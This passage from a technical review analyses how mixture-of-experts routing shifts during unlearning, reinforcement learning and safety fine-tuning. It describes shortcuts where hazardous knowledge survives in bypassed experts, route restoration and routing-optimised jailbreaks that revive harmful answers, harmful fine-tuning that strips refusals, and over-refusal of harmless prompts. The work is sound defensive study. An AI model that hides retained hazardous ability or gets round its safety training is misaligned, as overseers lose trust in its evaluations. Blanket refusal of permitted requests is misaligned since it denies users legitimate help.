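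They then tested the models on 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, with 160 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. The updated models scored slightly higher at most values of K, and the confidence bands did not overlap for part of the range. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and treat them as "a minimal existence check". The experts evidently had some useful ability that the original router did not use. Ordinary training might not find routes that use this ability, because it doesn't compare alternative routes for the same token.

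Their analysis before the update also suggests that routes matter much more for some tokens than for others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer, they compared the standard route with 32 sampled alternatives. About 79% of tokens were easy to predict under almost any route, and for these the best route raised the probability of the correct token only from 99.6% to 99.8%. For the hardest 7%, it raised the probability from 40% to 61%. Some gain is inevitable when comparing a single route with the best of 33, but the gap between easy and hard tokens suggests that rerouting a few important tokens could change an answer while most of the text stays the same.

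### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

Rerouting matters more if the router's choices are related to what experts do, and Ahrac and colleagues give a reason to expect a close relationship. For a given token, the gradients on a router row and on each row of an expert's input matrices are all multiples of the same hidden state x. So when a token reaches an expert, training changes the expert's input rows and its router row along the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount or with the same sign. Over many tokens, both come to reflect the inputs the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

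They tested it in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by measuring how strongly the selected experts' neurons responded to the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Higher router scores went with stronger responses in all three models. Selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones in every OLMoE layer, but in the other two models this difference nearly disappeared for one of the two input matrices.

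To test for a causal effect, Ahrac and colleagues removed the part of the experts' input that lay along the router row, without changing which experts ran or how much weight each had. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did. In the remaining layer, it slightly lowered the loss. The direction that leads the router to select an expert thus seems to carry information that the expert uses.

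This probably affects shortcuts in two ways, though Ahrac and colleagues did not study unlearning. First, a bypassed expert and its router row may remain well matched, because both stop receiving gradients from a rerouted token at the same time. In the toy layer, raising expert 2's score by less than 0.1 after the fourth step would make the router select it again. Second, the replacement expert and its router row begin to learn from the rerouted tokens. If the new expert helps lower the training loss, its score rises and the new route becomes more stable.

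Load balancing can weaken the coupling. Ahrac and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the layer, in the model trained with a load-balancing loss, and 0.13 to 0.32 in the model that used adjustable biases instead. A similarity of 1 means the rows point in the same direction. More similar rows tend to give experts more similar scores, so router updates of a given size might change the selection more easily, though this has yet to be tested.

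### Representation drift

A router's scores also change when its input changes. Suppose training freezes the router but updates earlier layers, so that the hidden state reaching it moves from x to x + Δx. This is representation drift. Expert 3 gains on expert 2 by

(Θ_3 − Θ_2) Δx

and replaces it if the gain exceeds the original margin of 0.3. Drift that raises both scores equally has no effect on which of the two runs. Even a small drift can change the selection, however, if it lies along the difference between the two router rows.

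Drift tends to grow with depth. A changed expert in layer 5 alters the input to layer 6, so the router there may select a different expert. That expert's output then alters the input to layer 7. Attention also spreads the change to later tokens.

Some drift is a side effect of training, but some of it can lower the loss precisely because it changes the scores. Freezing the router prevents updates to Θ, but the gradient still passes through the router to earlier layers. The router's contribution to the gradient on the hidden state is

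Σ_{j ∈ S(x)} w_j ⟨∂L/∂y, f_j − y⟩ Θ_jᵀ

In the toy layer, this moves x away from expert 2's router row and towards expert 1's. Earlier layers can therefore learn to produce a hidden state that the frozen router no longer sends to expert 2, which may be a router shortcut.

Results from Ahrac and colleagues also help explain why drift can harm general performance. The researchers replaced the learned router in a one-billion-parameter model with running averages of the hidden states that each expert had processed. When trained from scratch, this model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only 2.6% higher than that of a model with a learned router. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a summary of the hidden states that belong with each expert. If training shifts those states while the router stays fixed, the summary becomes outdated.

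### What happened when researchers froze the router

Zhu and colleagues froze every router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and used RMU to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material. They measured routing stability (RS), which compares the experts selected before and after training and equals 1 if none have changed. They measured retained accuracy on MMLU, where the original model scored about 0.70.

| Router during unlearning | WMDP accuracy | Retained accuracy | Routing stability |
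|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Frozen | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Freezing the routers made expert selections more stable, but they still changed substantially. The model selects eight experts per layer, so the RS of 0.43 in the ordinary run corresponds to about 3.2 replacements, and the RS of 0.57 with frozen routers to about 2.2. Freezing the routers therefore left about two thirds as many replacements. This does not mean that drift caused two thirds of the shift in the ordinary run, because freezing the routers may have led to larger updates elsewhere.

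The choice of RMU probably matters because its loss, in the form that Zhu and colleagues give, depends only on the hidden states at one chosen layer. Parameters in later layers can't affect those states, so they receive no gradient, and any substantial change in selection there must come from drift. Freezing the routers can therefore prevent direct router updates only up to the chosen layer. Gradient ascent and NPO use the model's final output, so they send gradients to routers throughout the model, and freezing might make a larger difference. It still wouldn't be enough to keep the routes from changing, since Zhuang and colleagues also saw selections shift under gradient ascent with frozen routers.

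Freezing the routers also failed to protect general ability. Retained accuracy was 0.32 with frozen routers and 0.35 with trainable ones, both close to guessing. The 0.03 difference is too small to show that freezing made things worse. Zhu and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.02 in a related set of experiments with one run per setting. They attribute the poor result to drift, since a frozen router can't adjust to the new hidden states. Their own method, GRIP, instead constrains how the router may change, and kept retained accuracy at about 0.65.

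These RS values were measured on the retain set, so they show that ordinary inputs reached different experts. They don't show whether hazardous questions bypassed the experts that held the answers. Zhu and colleagues did not run their expert-forcing tests on the frozen-router model, so its WMDP score of 0.26 could mean that the knowledge was erased, that it remains in bypassed experts, or that the hidden states are too distorted for any expert to use.

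## How to measure whether expert selection has changed

To measure a selection shift, researchers run the same text through the original and the trained model and record which experts each one selects. If the models wrote their own answers instead, the answers would soon diverge, and different tokens would reach different experts even if training had not changed the routing.

Papers on rerouting summarise these records in several ways. The overlap ratio and routing stability compare the selected experts token by token. KL divergence compares router probabilities, and activation rates show how often each expert runs. These four measures can lead to completely different conclusions about the same change.

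### Overlap ratio and routing stability

The overlap ratio is the share of the originally selected experts that the trained model still selects. If S_pre and S_post are the sets of k experts selected for a token before and after training, then

overlap = |S_pre ∩ S_post| / k

This is the quantity that Zhuang and colleagues saw fall steadily during gradient ascent. Routing stability (RS) has the same numerator but divides by the number of different experts in the two sets combined:

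RS = |S_pre ∩ S_post| / |S_pre ∪ S_post|

This ratio is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. Zhu and colleagues calculate it for each input and average it over inputs and MoE layers.

Suppose training replaces m of the k experts. The two sets then share k − m experts and contain k + m different ones, so the overlap is (k − m)/k and RS is (k − m)/(k + m). For a model that selects eight experts, this gives:

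| Experts replaced | Overlap ratio | RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RS falls faster than the overlap ratio. Solving for the number of changed experts gives m = k(1 − RS)/(1 + RS), so an RS of 0.5 means that about 2.7 of eight experts have changed, rather than half. Zhu and colleagues measured an RS of 0.21, equivalent to about 5.2 of eight experts changing, after unlearning WMDP's cybersecurity material with gradient difference.

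This conversion is exact only if the same number of experts changes everywhere. When the changes are uneven, the true average is always higher than the formula's result. For example, if half the tokens keep all eight experts and the other half keep none, RS averages 0.5 and the formula gives 2.7 replacements, but the true average is four. For an RS of 0.21, the true average is between 5.2 and 6.3 replacements.

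### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated routers would sometimes select the same expert. If each picks k of E experts at random, the overlap ratio averages k/E. The chance level for RS takes more work, because each possible number of shared experts i gives a different RS:

chance RS = Σ_i P(i) · i/(2k − i), with P(i) = C(k, i) · C(E − k, k − i) / C(E, k)

Here P(i) is the probability of sharing exactly i experts, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For example, Mixtral selects two of eight experts, so there are 28 possible pairs. One pair matches the original pair fully, 12 share one expert with it and 15 share none. Their RS values are 1, 1/3 and 0, so the average is (1 + 12/3)/28 ≈ 0.18.

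| Model | Experts selected | Chance overlap | Chance RS | RS after one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Raw RS values are therefore hard to compare across models. In Mixtral, an RS of 0.33 means that one expert has changed, and it is less than twice the chance level. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same value means that four experts have changed, and it is about ten times the chance level. Rescaling to (RS − chance)/(1 − chance) sets chance to zero and lowers Mixtral's 0.33 to 0.19, but Qwen3's only to 0.31.

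Converting RS to the fraction of experts replaced helps when comparing models that select different numbers of experts. Zhu and colleagues report RS values after RMU of 0.43 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.35 in Qwen1.5-MoE, which mean that about 40% and 48% of the selected experts were replaced.

The chance levels in the table assume that a router picks every expert equally often, which is unrealistic for text on a single topic. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, a few experts per layer process most WMDP tokens. In an extreme case, the model would pick six experts at random from the same nine for every token. RS would then average about 0.51, ten times the chance level in the table, even though the overlap would be due to chance. A more realistic baseline would compare each token's original experts with those of a different token from the same set of texts.

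### Router probabilities and activation rates

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a layer with original router probabilities p_j and new probabilities q_j, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

It is zero when the distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and depends on which distribution comes first. Liang and colleagues average the router's probabilities over a set of prompts before comparing them, so p_j is expert j's average probability, not its probability for a single token.

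An expert's activation rate is the share of tokens for which the router selects it. Changes in this rate show which experts have gained or lost tokens, which a single RS value can't show. The rates in a layer add up to k, so if one expert's rate falls, the others' must rise by the same total. Liang and colleagues used both measures on OLMoE and found that full safety fine-tuning gave KL divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 on jailbreak prompts and lowered the activation rate of safety-critical experts by 15 to 18%.

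The toy layer shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table compares four changes, using probabilities from a softmax over all four experts. In the third row, a second token starts with the first token's scores in reverse order, so it uses experts 4 and 3. Training then swaps the two tokens' scores.

| Change | Overlap ratio | RS | KL of average probabilities | Largest change in an activation rate |
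|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's score rises from 2.0 to 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Expert 3's score rises from 1.2 to 1.51 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Two tokens exchange all their experts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 2 loses the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first change is the case of dominance described earlier. Measures based on selection can't detect it. Muennighoff and colleagues also point out that during pretraining, a router that already selects the experts it will select at the end can still change how much weight each one gets.

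In the second row, half the layer's selected experts have changed, but KL divergence is close to zero because the router's probabilities barely move. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a change in expert selection.

One way to catch both changes is to take the smaller of each expert's routing weights before and after training, and add these up across experts. The sum is 1 if nothing has changed and 0 if the two selections have no expert in common. The sums for the first and second rows are close (0.65 and 0.62) because both changes move a similar share of the layer's output away from expert 2.

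Any measure that averages over tokens before comparing misses the change in the third row. Each token is routed to entirely different experts, but the layer as a whole uses every expert as often as before. Calculating KL divergence for each token and then averaging gives 0.64 instead of zero.

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE without a load-balancing loss and checked whether its routing had suffered. The loss, which they still measured, went from 12.22 to 12.16 on the fine-tuning data, and the pattern of expert use stayed about the same through both stages of fine-tuning. They concluded that leaving out the loss did not substantially affect routing. These results are good evidence that the experts remained balanced, but individual tokens could have changed experts without affecting either one.

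No routing measure can detect the fourth change, in which the route stays the same but the knowledge is gone. Successful unlearning should look like this, but a model that had never been trained to forget would give the same routing figures. Evaluators therefore have to read these measures together with the model's behaviour.

Overlap and RS also count all selected experts equally. Replacing the expert with the largest weight counts as much as replacing the one with the smallest, though the first change will usually affect the output more. Repeating the calculation for only the top one, two or four experts can help distinguish these changes.

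### Which inputs to measure

Zhu and colleagues measure RS on the retain set, which suits their aim of protecting general ability. But RS on that set can be 1 even if the router now sends every hazardous question to different experts.

They argue that stability on the retain set carries over to the forget set to some extent, because both kinds of input share the same router rows. An update that leaves a row's scores unchanged on retain-set inputs has less freedom to change them on forget-set inputs. One of their experiments suggests that this link may be weak. When they constrained router updates using only the forget set, RS on the retain set rose only from 0.43 to 0.51. Constraints based on the retain set may carry over better because it is broader, but confirming this would require a measurement on the forget set.

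Zhuang and colleagues did measure overlap on the forget set, so their curves are direct evidence of whether hazardous inputs were rerouted to different experts. The two papers' overlap figures are not interchangeable because they use different formulas and different inputs.

Even on the retain set, RS is a poor guide to how much ability survives. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, unlearning with RMU and with NPO gave almost the same RS, 0.43 and 0.45, but retained accuracy was 0.35 after RMU and 0.48 after NPO. Part of that gap may be because NPO caused less forgetting, since WMDP accuracy fell only to 0.33 after NPO, compared with 0.26 after RMU.

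A thorough test would report routing changes separately for the forget set, the retain set, and a third set of unrelated text, which would show how much routing has changed in general. It should also specify which tokens it includes, because Zhu and colleagues' formula treats each query as having one hidden state per layer, but a query has many tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the last token before the answer may matter more than the rest of the question.

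### How an average can hide a shift

Suppose a question has 100 tokens and only five of them, such as the name of a piece of malware, depend on hazardous knowledge. Training makes the router select eight different experts for those five tokens in eight of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers and changes nothing else. The average RS is 1 − 0.05 · 8/48 ≈ 0.99, even though the only tokens that matter keep none of their original experts in those eight layers.

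Averaging over layers has the same effect. If every token changed all its experts in three of the 48 layers, RS would be 45/48 ≈ 0.94, the lowest value that Zhu and colleagues report for GRIP. Nothing suggests that the remaining changes under GRIP are concentrated like this, but the average doesn't rule this out.

Some evidence suggests that relevant experts can cluster in a few layers. When Liang and colleagues identified safety-critical experts in OLMoE batch by batch, 86 to 96% of them were in the first four of 16 layers. If training replaced one of the eight experts selected for each token in those four layers, the average RS across all 16 layers would still be 0.94. However, the clustering may reflect the selection method more than where unsafe behaviour arises. The average difference in activation between jailbreaks and refused prompts was similar across all layers, and Liang and colleagues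 attribute the clustering to early-layer routing varying more from batch to batch.

Reporting RS separately for each layer, along with the lowest values across tokens, would reveal such shifts. Averages are still useful for showing that routing has changed a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence that it hasn't changed.

### Changes without any training

Some tokens switch experts even when a model's parameters stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two experts' scores are nearly tied at the cut-off, this rounding difference can change which one runs.

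The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, the inference engine, and train the model with another, the training engine. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared the two engines using Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference engine, then ran the same text through the training engine with the same parameters.

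They counted the differences in three ways:

- About 10% of routers selected different experts, counting each layer separately for each token.
- About 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.
- The average token had different experts in about six of its 48 layers.

All three figures describe the same comparison. If each of the 10% of routers changed one expert out of eight, RS would be about 0.98, so 94% and 0.98 can refer to the same small disturbance. If the differences had occurred independently at a rate of 10% per layer, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one, so the differences were somewhat clustered.

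Differences in software or numerical precision between the recordings of the original and trained models could produce an RS of 0.98 even if training changed nothing. Running the original model under both setups would show how much of the shift is noise.

These small differences can still affect the output. Ma and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.0015 between the two engines' next-token probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. They then made the training engine use the experts that the inference engine had selected, while recalculating their weights. The divergence fell to 0.00075, closing almost 90% of the gap between the two models. In this case, changes in selection mattered much more than changes in weights. That may not hold for unlearning, which can change the weights far more than rounding does.

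### Changes during pretraining

Early studies of routing change looked at pretraining. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) examined BASE Layer, an older design that sends each token to a single expert. For each token in a validation set, they found the last training step at which its assigned expert differed from its final expert. This step came after the first 20% of training for 40.9% of tokens, after the halfway point for 29.1%, and in the last fifth of training for 15.4%. The test is strict because one brief switch late in training is enough to count a token as unstable.

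Muennighoff and colleagues later introduced router saturation, which is the overlap ratio between a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and the final model. They measured it for OLMoE on ordinary web text. In the most settled layers, saturation was already about 60% after 1% of pretraining, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and about 80% after 40% of pretraining. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer settled much more slowly than the rest.

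*FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another family of models that select eight experts. In most layers, over 70% of selections matched the final model's by the middle of training. Agreement was higher when the comparison covered only the highest-ranked experts, but in OLMoE the single top expert took longer to settle than the top eight as a group. Given this disagreement, it is unsafe to assume that changes mostly affect experts with little weight.

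The router's design also affects how much routing changes during training, so a normal amount of change for one model may be unusual for another. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found that routing settled noticeably faster when the weights came from a normalised sigmoid than from a softmax.

### Changes during reinforcement learning

Routing continues to change after pretraining. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that each reinforcement-learning update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same answer. That is an average of 0.8 of the eight experts selected per layer, for an RS of about 0.82. Ma and colleagues also found a 10% change, but they counted routers instead of experts, so their shift is much smaller. If 10% of routers change one expert each, only 1.25% of the selected experts change.

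The shifts matter in reinforcement learning because many algorithms use the ratio of each token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the older copy that generated it. When the two copies use different experts, this ratio can swing widely for individual tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that these swings could prevent GRPO, a standard algorithm, from converging. Their algorithm, GSPO, compares the likelihood of whole answers, which varies less.

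Another remedy is routing replay, which records which experts the older copy selected and makes the updated model use them during training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions. One records the training engine's selections, which deals with changes caused by updates. The other, which Ma and colleagues developed, records the inference engine's selections, so it also deals with rounding differences. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stabilizing reinforcement learning in MoE models.

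Replay trains the model on routes that the updated router might not select. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* warns that this can bias training and says it is hard to tell whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *PR2* (2026) adds that replay may keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would have started to use.

Replay also complicates measurement. If researchers log the experts that run during training, the overlap with the older copy will be perfect because replay forces the same selection. But replay usually fixes only which experts run. In the version that *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses, the current router still calculates their weights, so it still receives a gradient, and the experts it would select without replay can change. Researchers therefore have to measure the trained model's selection with replay turned off.

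### Is the shift in unlearning unusually large?

The table converts these results to a common scale. The conversions are approximate and assume that changes are spread evenly. The OLMoE figures are for the most settled layers, so the typical layer changed more.

| Comparison | Model | Selected experts replaced | RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters, different software | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 0.98 |
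| Before and after one reinforcement-learning update | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 10% | 0.82 |
| 40% of pretraining and final model | OLMoE | 20% | 0.67 |
| 1% of pretraining and final model | OLMoE | 40% | 0.43 |
| Before and after unlearning with RMU | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40% | 0.43 |
| Before and after unlearning with gradient difference | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65% | 0.21 |

Rounding can't explain the shifts in expert selection during unlearning. RMU changed about as many of Qwen3's selections as the last 99% of pretraining changed in OLMoE's most settled layers, and gradient difference changed considerably more. Both methods caused these shifts on the retain set, where unlearning was meant to leave the model as it was.

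It is less clear how much of the shift is specific to unlearning. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 training steps, so a single reinforcement-learning update is not a fair comparison. Multiplying the 10% per update by the number of steps would not work either, because tokens near the cut-off may switch back and forth. The missing control is a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on harmless text for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. If its RS also fell to about 0.4, the low values after unlearning would mostly reflect the fine-tuning itself. If its RS stayed near 0.8, the unlearning objective would be the more likely cause.

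## Safety fine-tuning that avoids unsafe experts

Safety fine-tuning can take the same shortcut as unlearning. A jailbreak may stop working because the model now sends it to experts that already refuse, while the experts that used to answer it are unchanged. Liang and colleagues' alignment-shortcut hypothesis is that this happens in full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, including the routers and experts.

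If they are right, restoring the old routes should bring back harmful answers, as should any new prompt that reaches the uncorrected experts. We should also see the model refuse more harmless requests, because it relies more heavily on experts that produce refusals.

### Finding the experts behind unsafe answers

Liang and colleagues find safety-critical experts using pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. Each pair has a plainly worded prompt that the model refuses and a jailbreak that it answers. They discard any pair that doesn't produce both responses, and repeat this check in every round of training because the model's responses change.

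For expert e in layer l, they then calculate the difference in activation rates:

Δ_{l,e} = P(expert runs | answered jailbreaks) − P(expert runs | refused prompts)

An expert that runs on 30% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the refused prompts has a difference of 0.20. The experts with the largest differences count as safety-critical. Liang and colleagues got the best results by selecting about 10 to 15% of the experts per layer, or 6 to 10 of OLMoE's 64. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026), which introduced SteerMoE, uses a similar comparison to choose which experts to switch on or off.

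This difference can't show that an expert causes harmful answers. The prompts in a pair differ in wording as well as in the response they get, so an expert might run more often on jailbreaks just because it handles unusual phrasing.

As a check, Liang and colleagues ranked OLMoE's experts by integrated gradients, a slower method that estimates how much each expert contributes to the output. About three quarters of the top 128 experts were also among those chosen by activation rate (Jaccard similarity 0.58 to 0.66), and repairing either set made the model about equally safe. Activation rate therefore seems a reasonable substitute, and it takes about 2.4 seconds per sample instead of 90 seconds.

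It is less clear whether different jailbreaks exploit the same experts. The sets of safety-critical experts for three families of jailbreak prompts had similarities of 0.31 to 0.38. Liang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 0.07, which assumes that the selected experts could be anywhere in the model. But most of the experts they selected for training were in the first four layers. Random sets of 128 experts with that concentration would have a similarity of about 0.25 to 0.30, only a little below the measured values. Selections based on averages across batches are spread evenly over the layers, so 0.07 would be the right baseline for those. Liang and colleagues don't specify which selections they compared.

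### Restoring the original routes

The main test of the hypothesis is route restoration. Liang and colleagues ran jailbreaks through the original OLMoE and recorded which experts its router selected in each layer. They then made the fine-tuned model use the same experts while it processed the same prompts, but let its own router select experts while it generated the answer.

The table shows harmlessness, the share of responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified as harmless, for the three prompt families, A to C.

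| Prompt family | Original model | After full fine-tuning | With original routes | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 73% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 51% |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 59% |

The last column is the drop under restoration divided by the improvement from training. For family A, training raised harmlessness by 0.52 and restoration lowered it by 0.38, so about 73% of the gain depended on the new routes.

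RASA trains the selected experts with the routers frozen and adjusts the routers separately. It lost only 0.04 to 0.06 in the same test.

The drops after full fine-tuning are too large to be noise. The main test set contains 100 harmful requests, and if the restoration test used the same ones, each restored score has a margin of error of about 0.10. The choice of judge probably matters little. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave RASA's responses scores only 0.04 to 0.05 lower, although Liang and colleagues did not use it to recheck the fully fine-tuned model.

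They repeated the experiment on Mixtral, which selects two of only eight experts per layer. Harmlessness again fell by about 0.4 when they restored the original routes, so the effect is not limited to models with many small experts.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gain that remained after restoration to partial repair of the experts. That is probably part of the explanation, but training also changed attention, and the model could still use new routes while generating text.

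### A large effect from a small average shift

Liang and colleagues also measured how far training had shifted OLMoE's average routing on the jailbreaks.

| Prompt family | KL divergence, full fine-tuning | KL divergence, RASA | Change in safety-critical activation, full fine-tuning | Change in safety-critical activation, RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.033 | 0.006 | −18% | −6% |
| B | 0.054 | 0.006 | −15% | −5% |
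| C | 0.022 | 0.004 | −16% | −5% |

Full fine-tuning shifted the average routing only slightly, though five to nine times as far as RASA did. Restoring the original routes still removed between half and three quarters of the safety gain.

One possible reason for this mismatch is that the averages hide large changes for a few tokens that turn an answer into a refusal. The safety-critical set may also be missing some of the experts that matter.

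A larger average shift also did not mean that more of the gain depended on it. Family B had the largest KL divergence but lost the smallest share of its gain under restoration. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Swapping experts between models

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the safety-critical experts were responsible for RASA's improvement. They swapped expert parameters between the original OLMoE and the RASA-trained version.

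| Model | Harmlessness |
|---|---|
| RASA-trained model | 1.00 |
| RASA-trained model with the selected experts reverted | 0.31 |
| RASA-trained model with as many random experts reverted | 0.92 |
| Original model | 0.10 |
| Original model with the repaired experts added | 0.74 |

Transplanting repaired experts into the original model produced 0.64 of the 0.90 improvement, or about 71%. This is good evidence that changing a limited set of experts can make the model much safer even with its original routers. The remaining improvement may come from RASA's router training or from repaired experts that were not transplanted.

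The comparison with random experts is weak evidence that the activation difference picked out the right experts. RASA leaves most experts unchanged, so reverting a random set mostly replaces parameters with identical ones. Harmlessness would have stayed high even if the activation difference had picked out the wrong experts.

The swaps also don't show what full fine-tuning did to the safety-critical experts, because the repaired experts came from RASA. A more direct test, which Liang and colleagues don't report, would move the safety-critical experts from the fully fine-tuned model into the original model. If full fine-tuning had left them uncorrected, harmlessness should stay close to 0.10.

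### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing everything, so Liang and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused. The ranges cover separate training runs on the three prompt families.

| Model | Original | RASA | Random experts trained | Full fine-tuning |
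|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.34–0.93 | 0.72–1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.05 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.36–0.60 | 0.50–0.97 |

RASA had a drawback too. When Liang and colleagues trained on all three families at once, both models refused 24% of the harmless prompts, almost five times Qwen3's original rate.

Full fine-tuning was much worse. After training on family B, OLMoE refused every harmless prompt. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 0.62 in the original model to about 0.01. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.38 to about zero, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped answering questions.

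The harmlessness scores match, so this is probably the same model whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.54 when its original routes were restored. Restoring them may have undone a general tendency to refuse, rather than a redirection of harmful prompts in particular. The drop still shows that much of the refusal depended on the new routes.

Blanket refusal may also explain why unfamiliar jailbreaks rarely worked on the fully fine-tuned model. After full fine-tuning on family A alone, OLMoE gave harmless responses to all prompts from family B and 98% of those from family C. After RASA training on the same family, the figures were only 18% and 20%. Full fine-tuning was weaker against prompts optimised to exploit routing. In tests by Liang and colleagues, these succeeded 60% of the time against the fully fine-tuned model, 12% against the RASA-trained model and 85% against the original.

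Training random experts also gives an ambiguous result. In OLMoE, it made the model as harmless as RASA did on the family used for training. Liang and colleagues interpret this as another shortcut, but the random experts may have learned to refuse almost anything, as the XSTest scores suggest. A restoration test could help separate these explanations, but Liang and colleagues don't report one for these models.

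### When fine-tuning moves prompts away from refusals

Fine-tuning can also do the opposite and route harmful prompts away from experts that produce refusals. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a few harmful examples in the training data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

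Kim and colleagues use "safety-critical" for experts that help a model refuse, which is almost the opposite of what Liang and colleagues mean by the term. "Refusing experts" is a clearer name. Kim and colleagues select the experts with the highest router probabilities on harmful instructions. Without harmless instructions for comparison, this method may also select experts that run on most prompts.

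They measure safety routing drift as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' router probabilities at the last token of a harmful instruction. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they compare the two models' routing on each prompt before averaging, but they don't measure drift over the rest of the prompt.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Safety routing drift and harmful responses increased during training and were strongly correlated. Training on 5,500 ordinary instructions also increased both, but by less.

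The correlation is weak evidence that drift caused the harmful responses, because almost anything that grows during training would correlate with them. Kim, Song and colleagues report a stronger test in slides for *SafeMoE*, the published version of the paper. When they gave the fine-tuned model the original model's routing weights, it produced fewer harmful responses.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues didn't change the parameters of the routers or the experts. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains small added matrices, and applied it only to attention. For OLMoE, the added matrices contained about a million parameters, or 0.015% of the model. All the changes in routing therefore came from representation drift.

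This is the reverse of the shortcut in safety training. Experts that favor refusals predict the harmful examples poorly, so routing such prompts away from them lowers the training loss. When the data is harmless, this rerouting doesn't directly lower the loss, and the drift is more likely a side effect.

### A penalty for changing routes

Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for safety routing drift:

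L_reg = average over harmful instructions and layers of KL(softmax(r_original / τ) ‖ softmax(r_current / τ))

r_original and r_current are the router scores of the original model and the model in training. The temperature τ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the highest-scoring experts. In the toy layer, the router probabilities are 0.45, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.08 when τ is 1, and 0.62, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.02 when τ is 0.5. The lower temperature therefore makes the penalty give more weight to expert 1 and less to expert 4.

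The method needs only 100 harmful instructions and no example answers. It records the original router scores once, before training starts. By default, it pauses ordinary fine-tuning once per epoch (a full pass through the training data) to update the model on the penalty. For OLMoE, this added about 2% to the training time.

The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful instructions that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled unsafe. The first three models were trained on the mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

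| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

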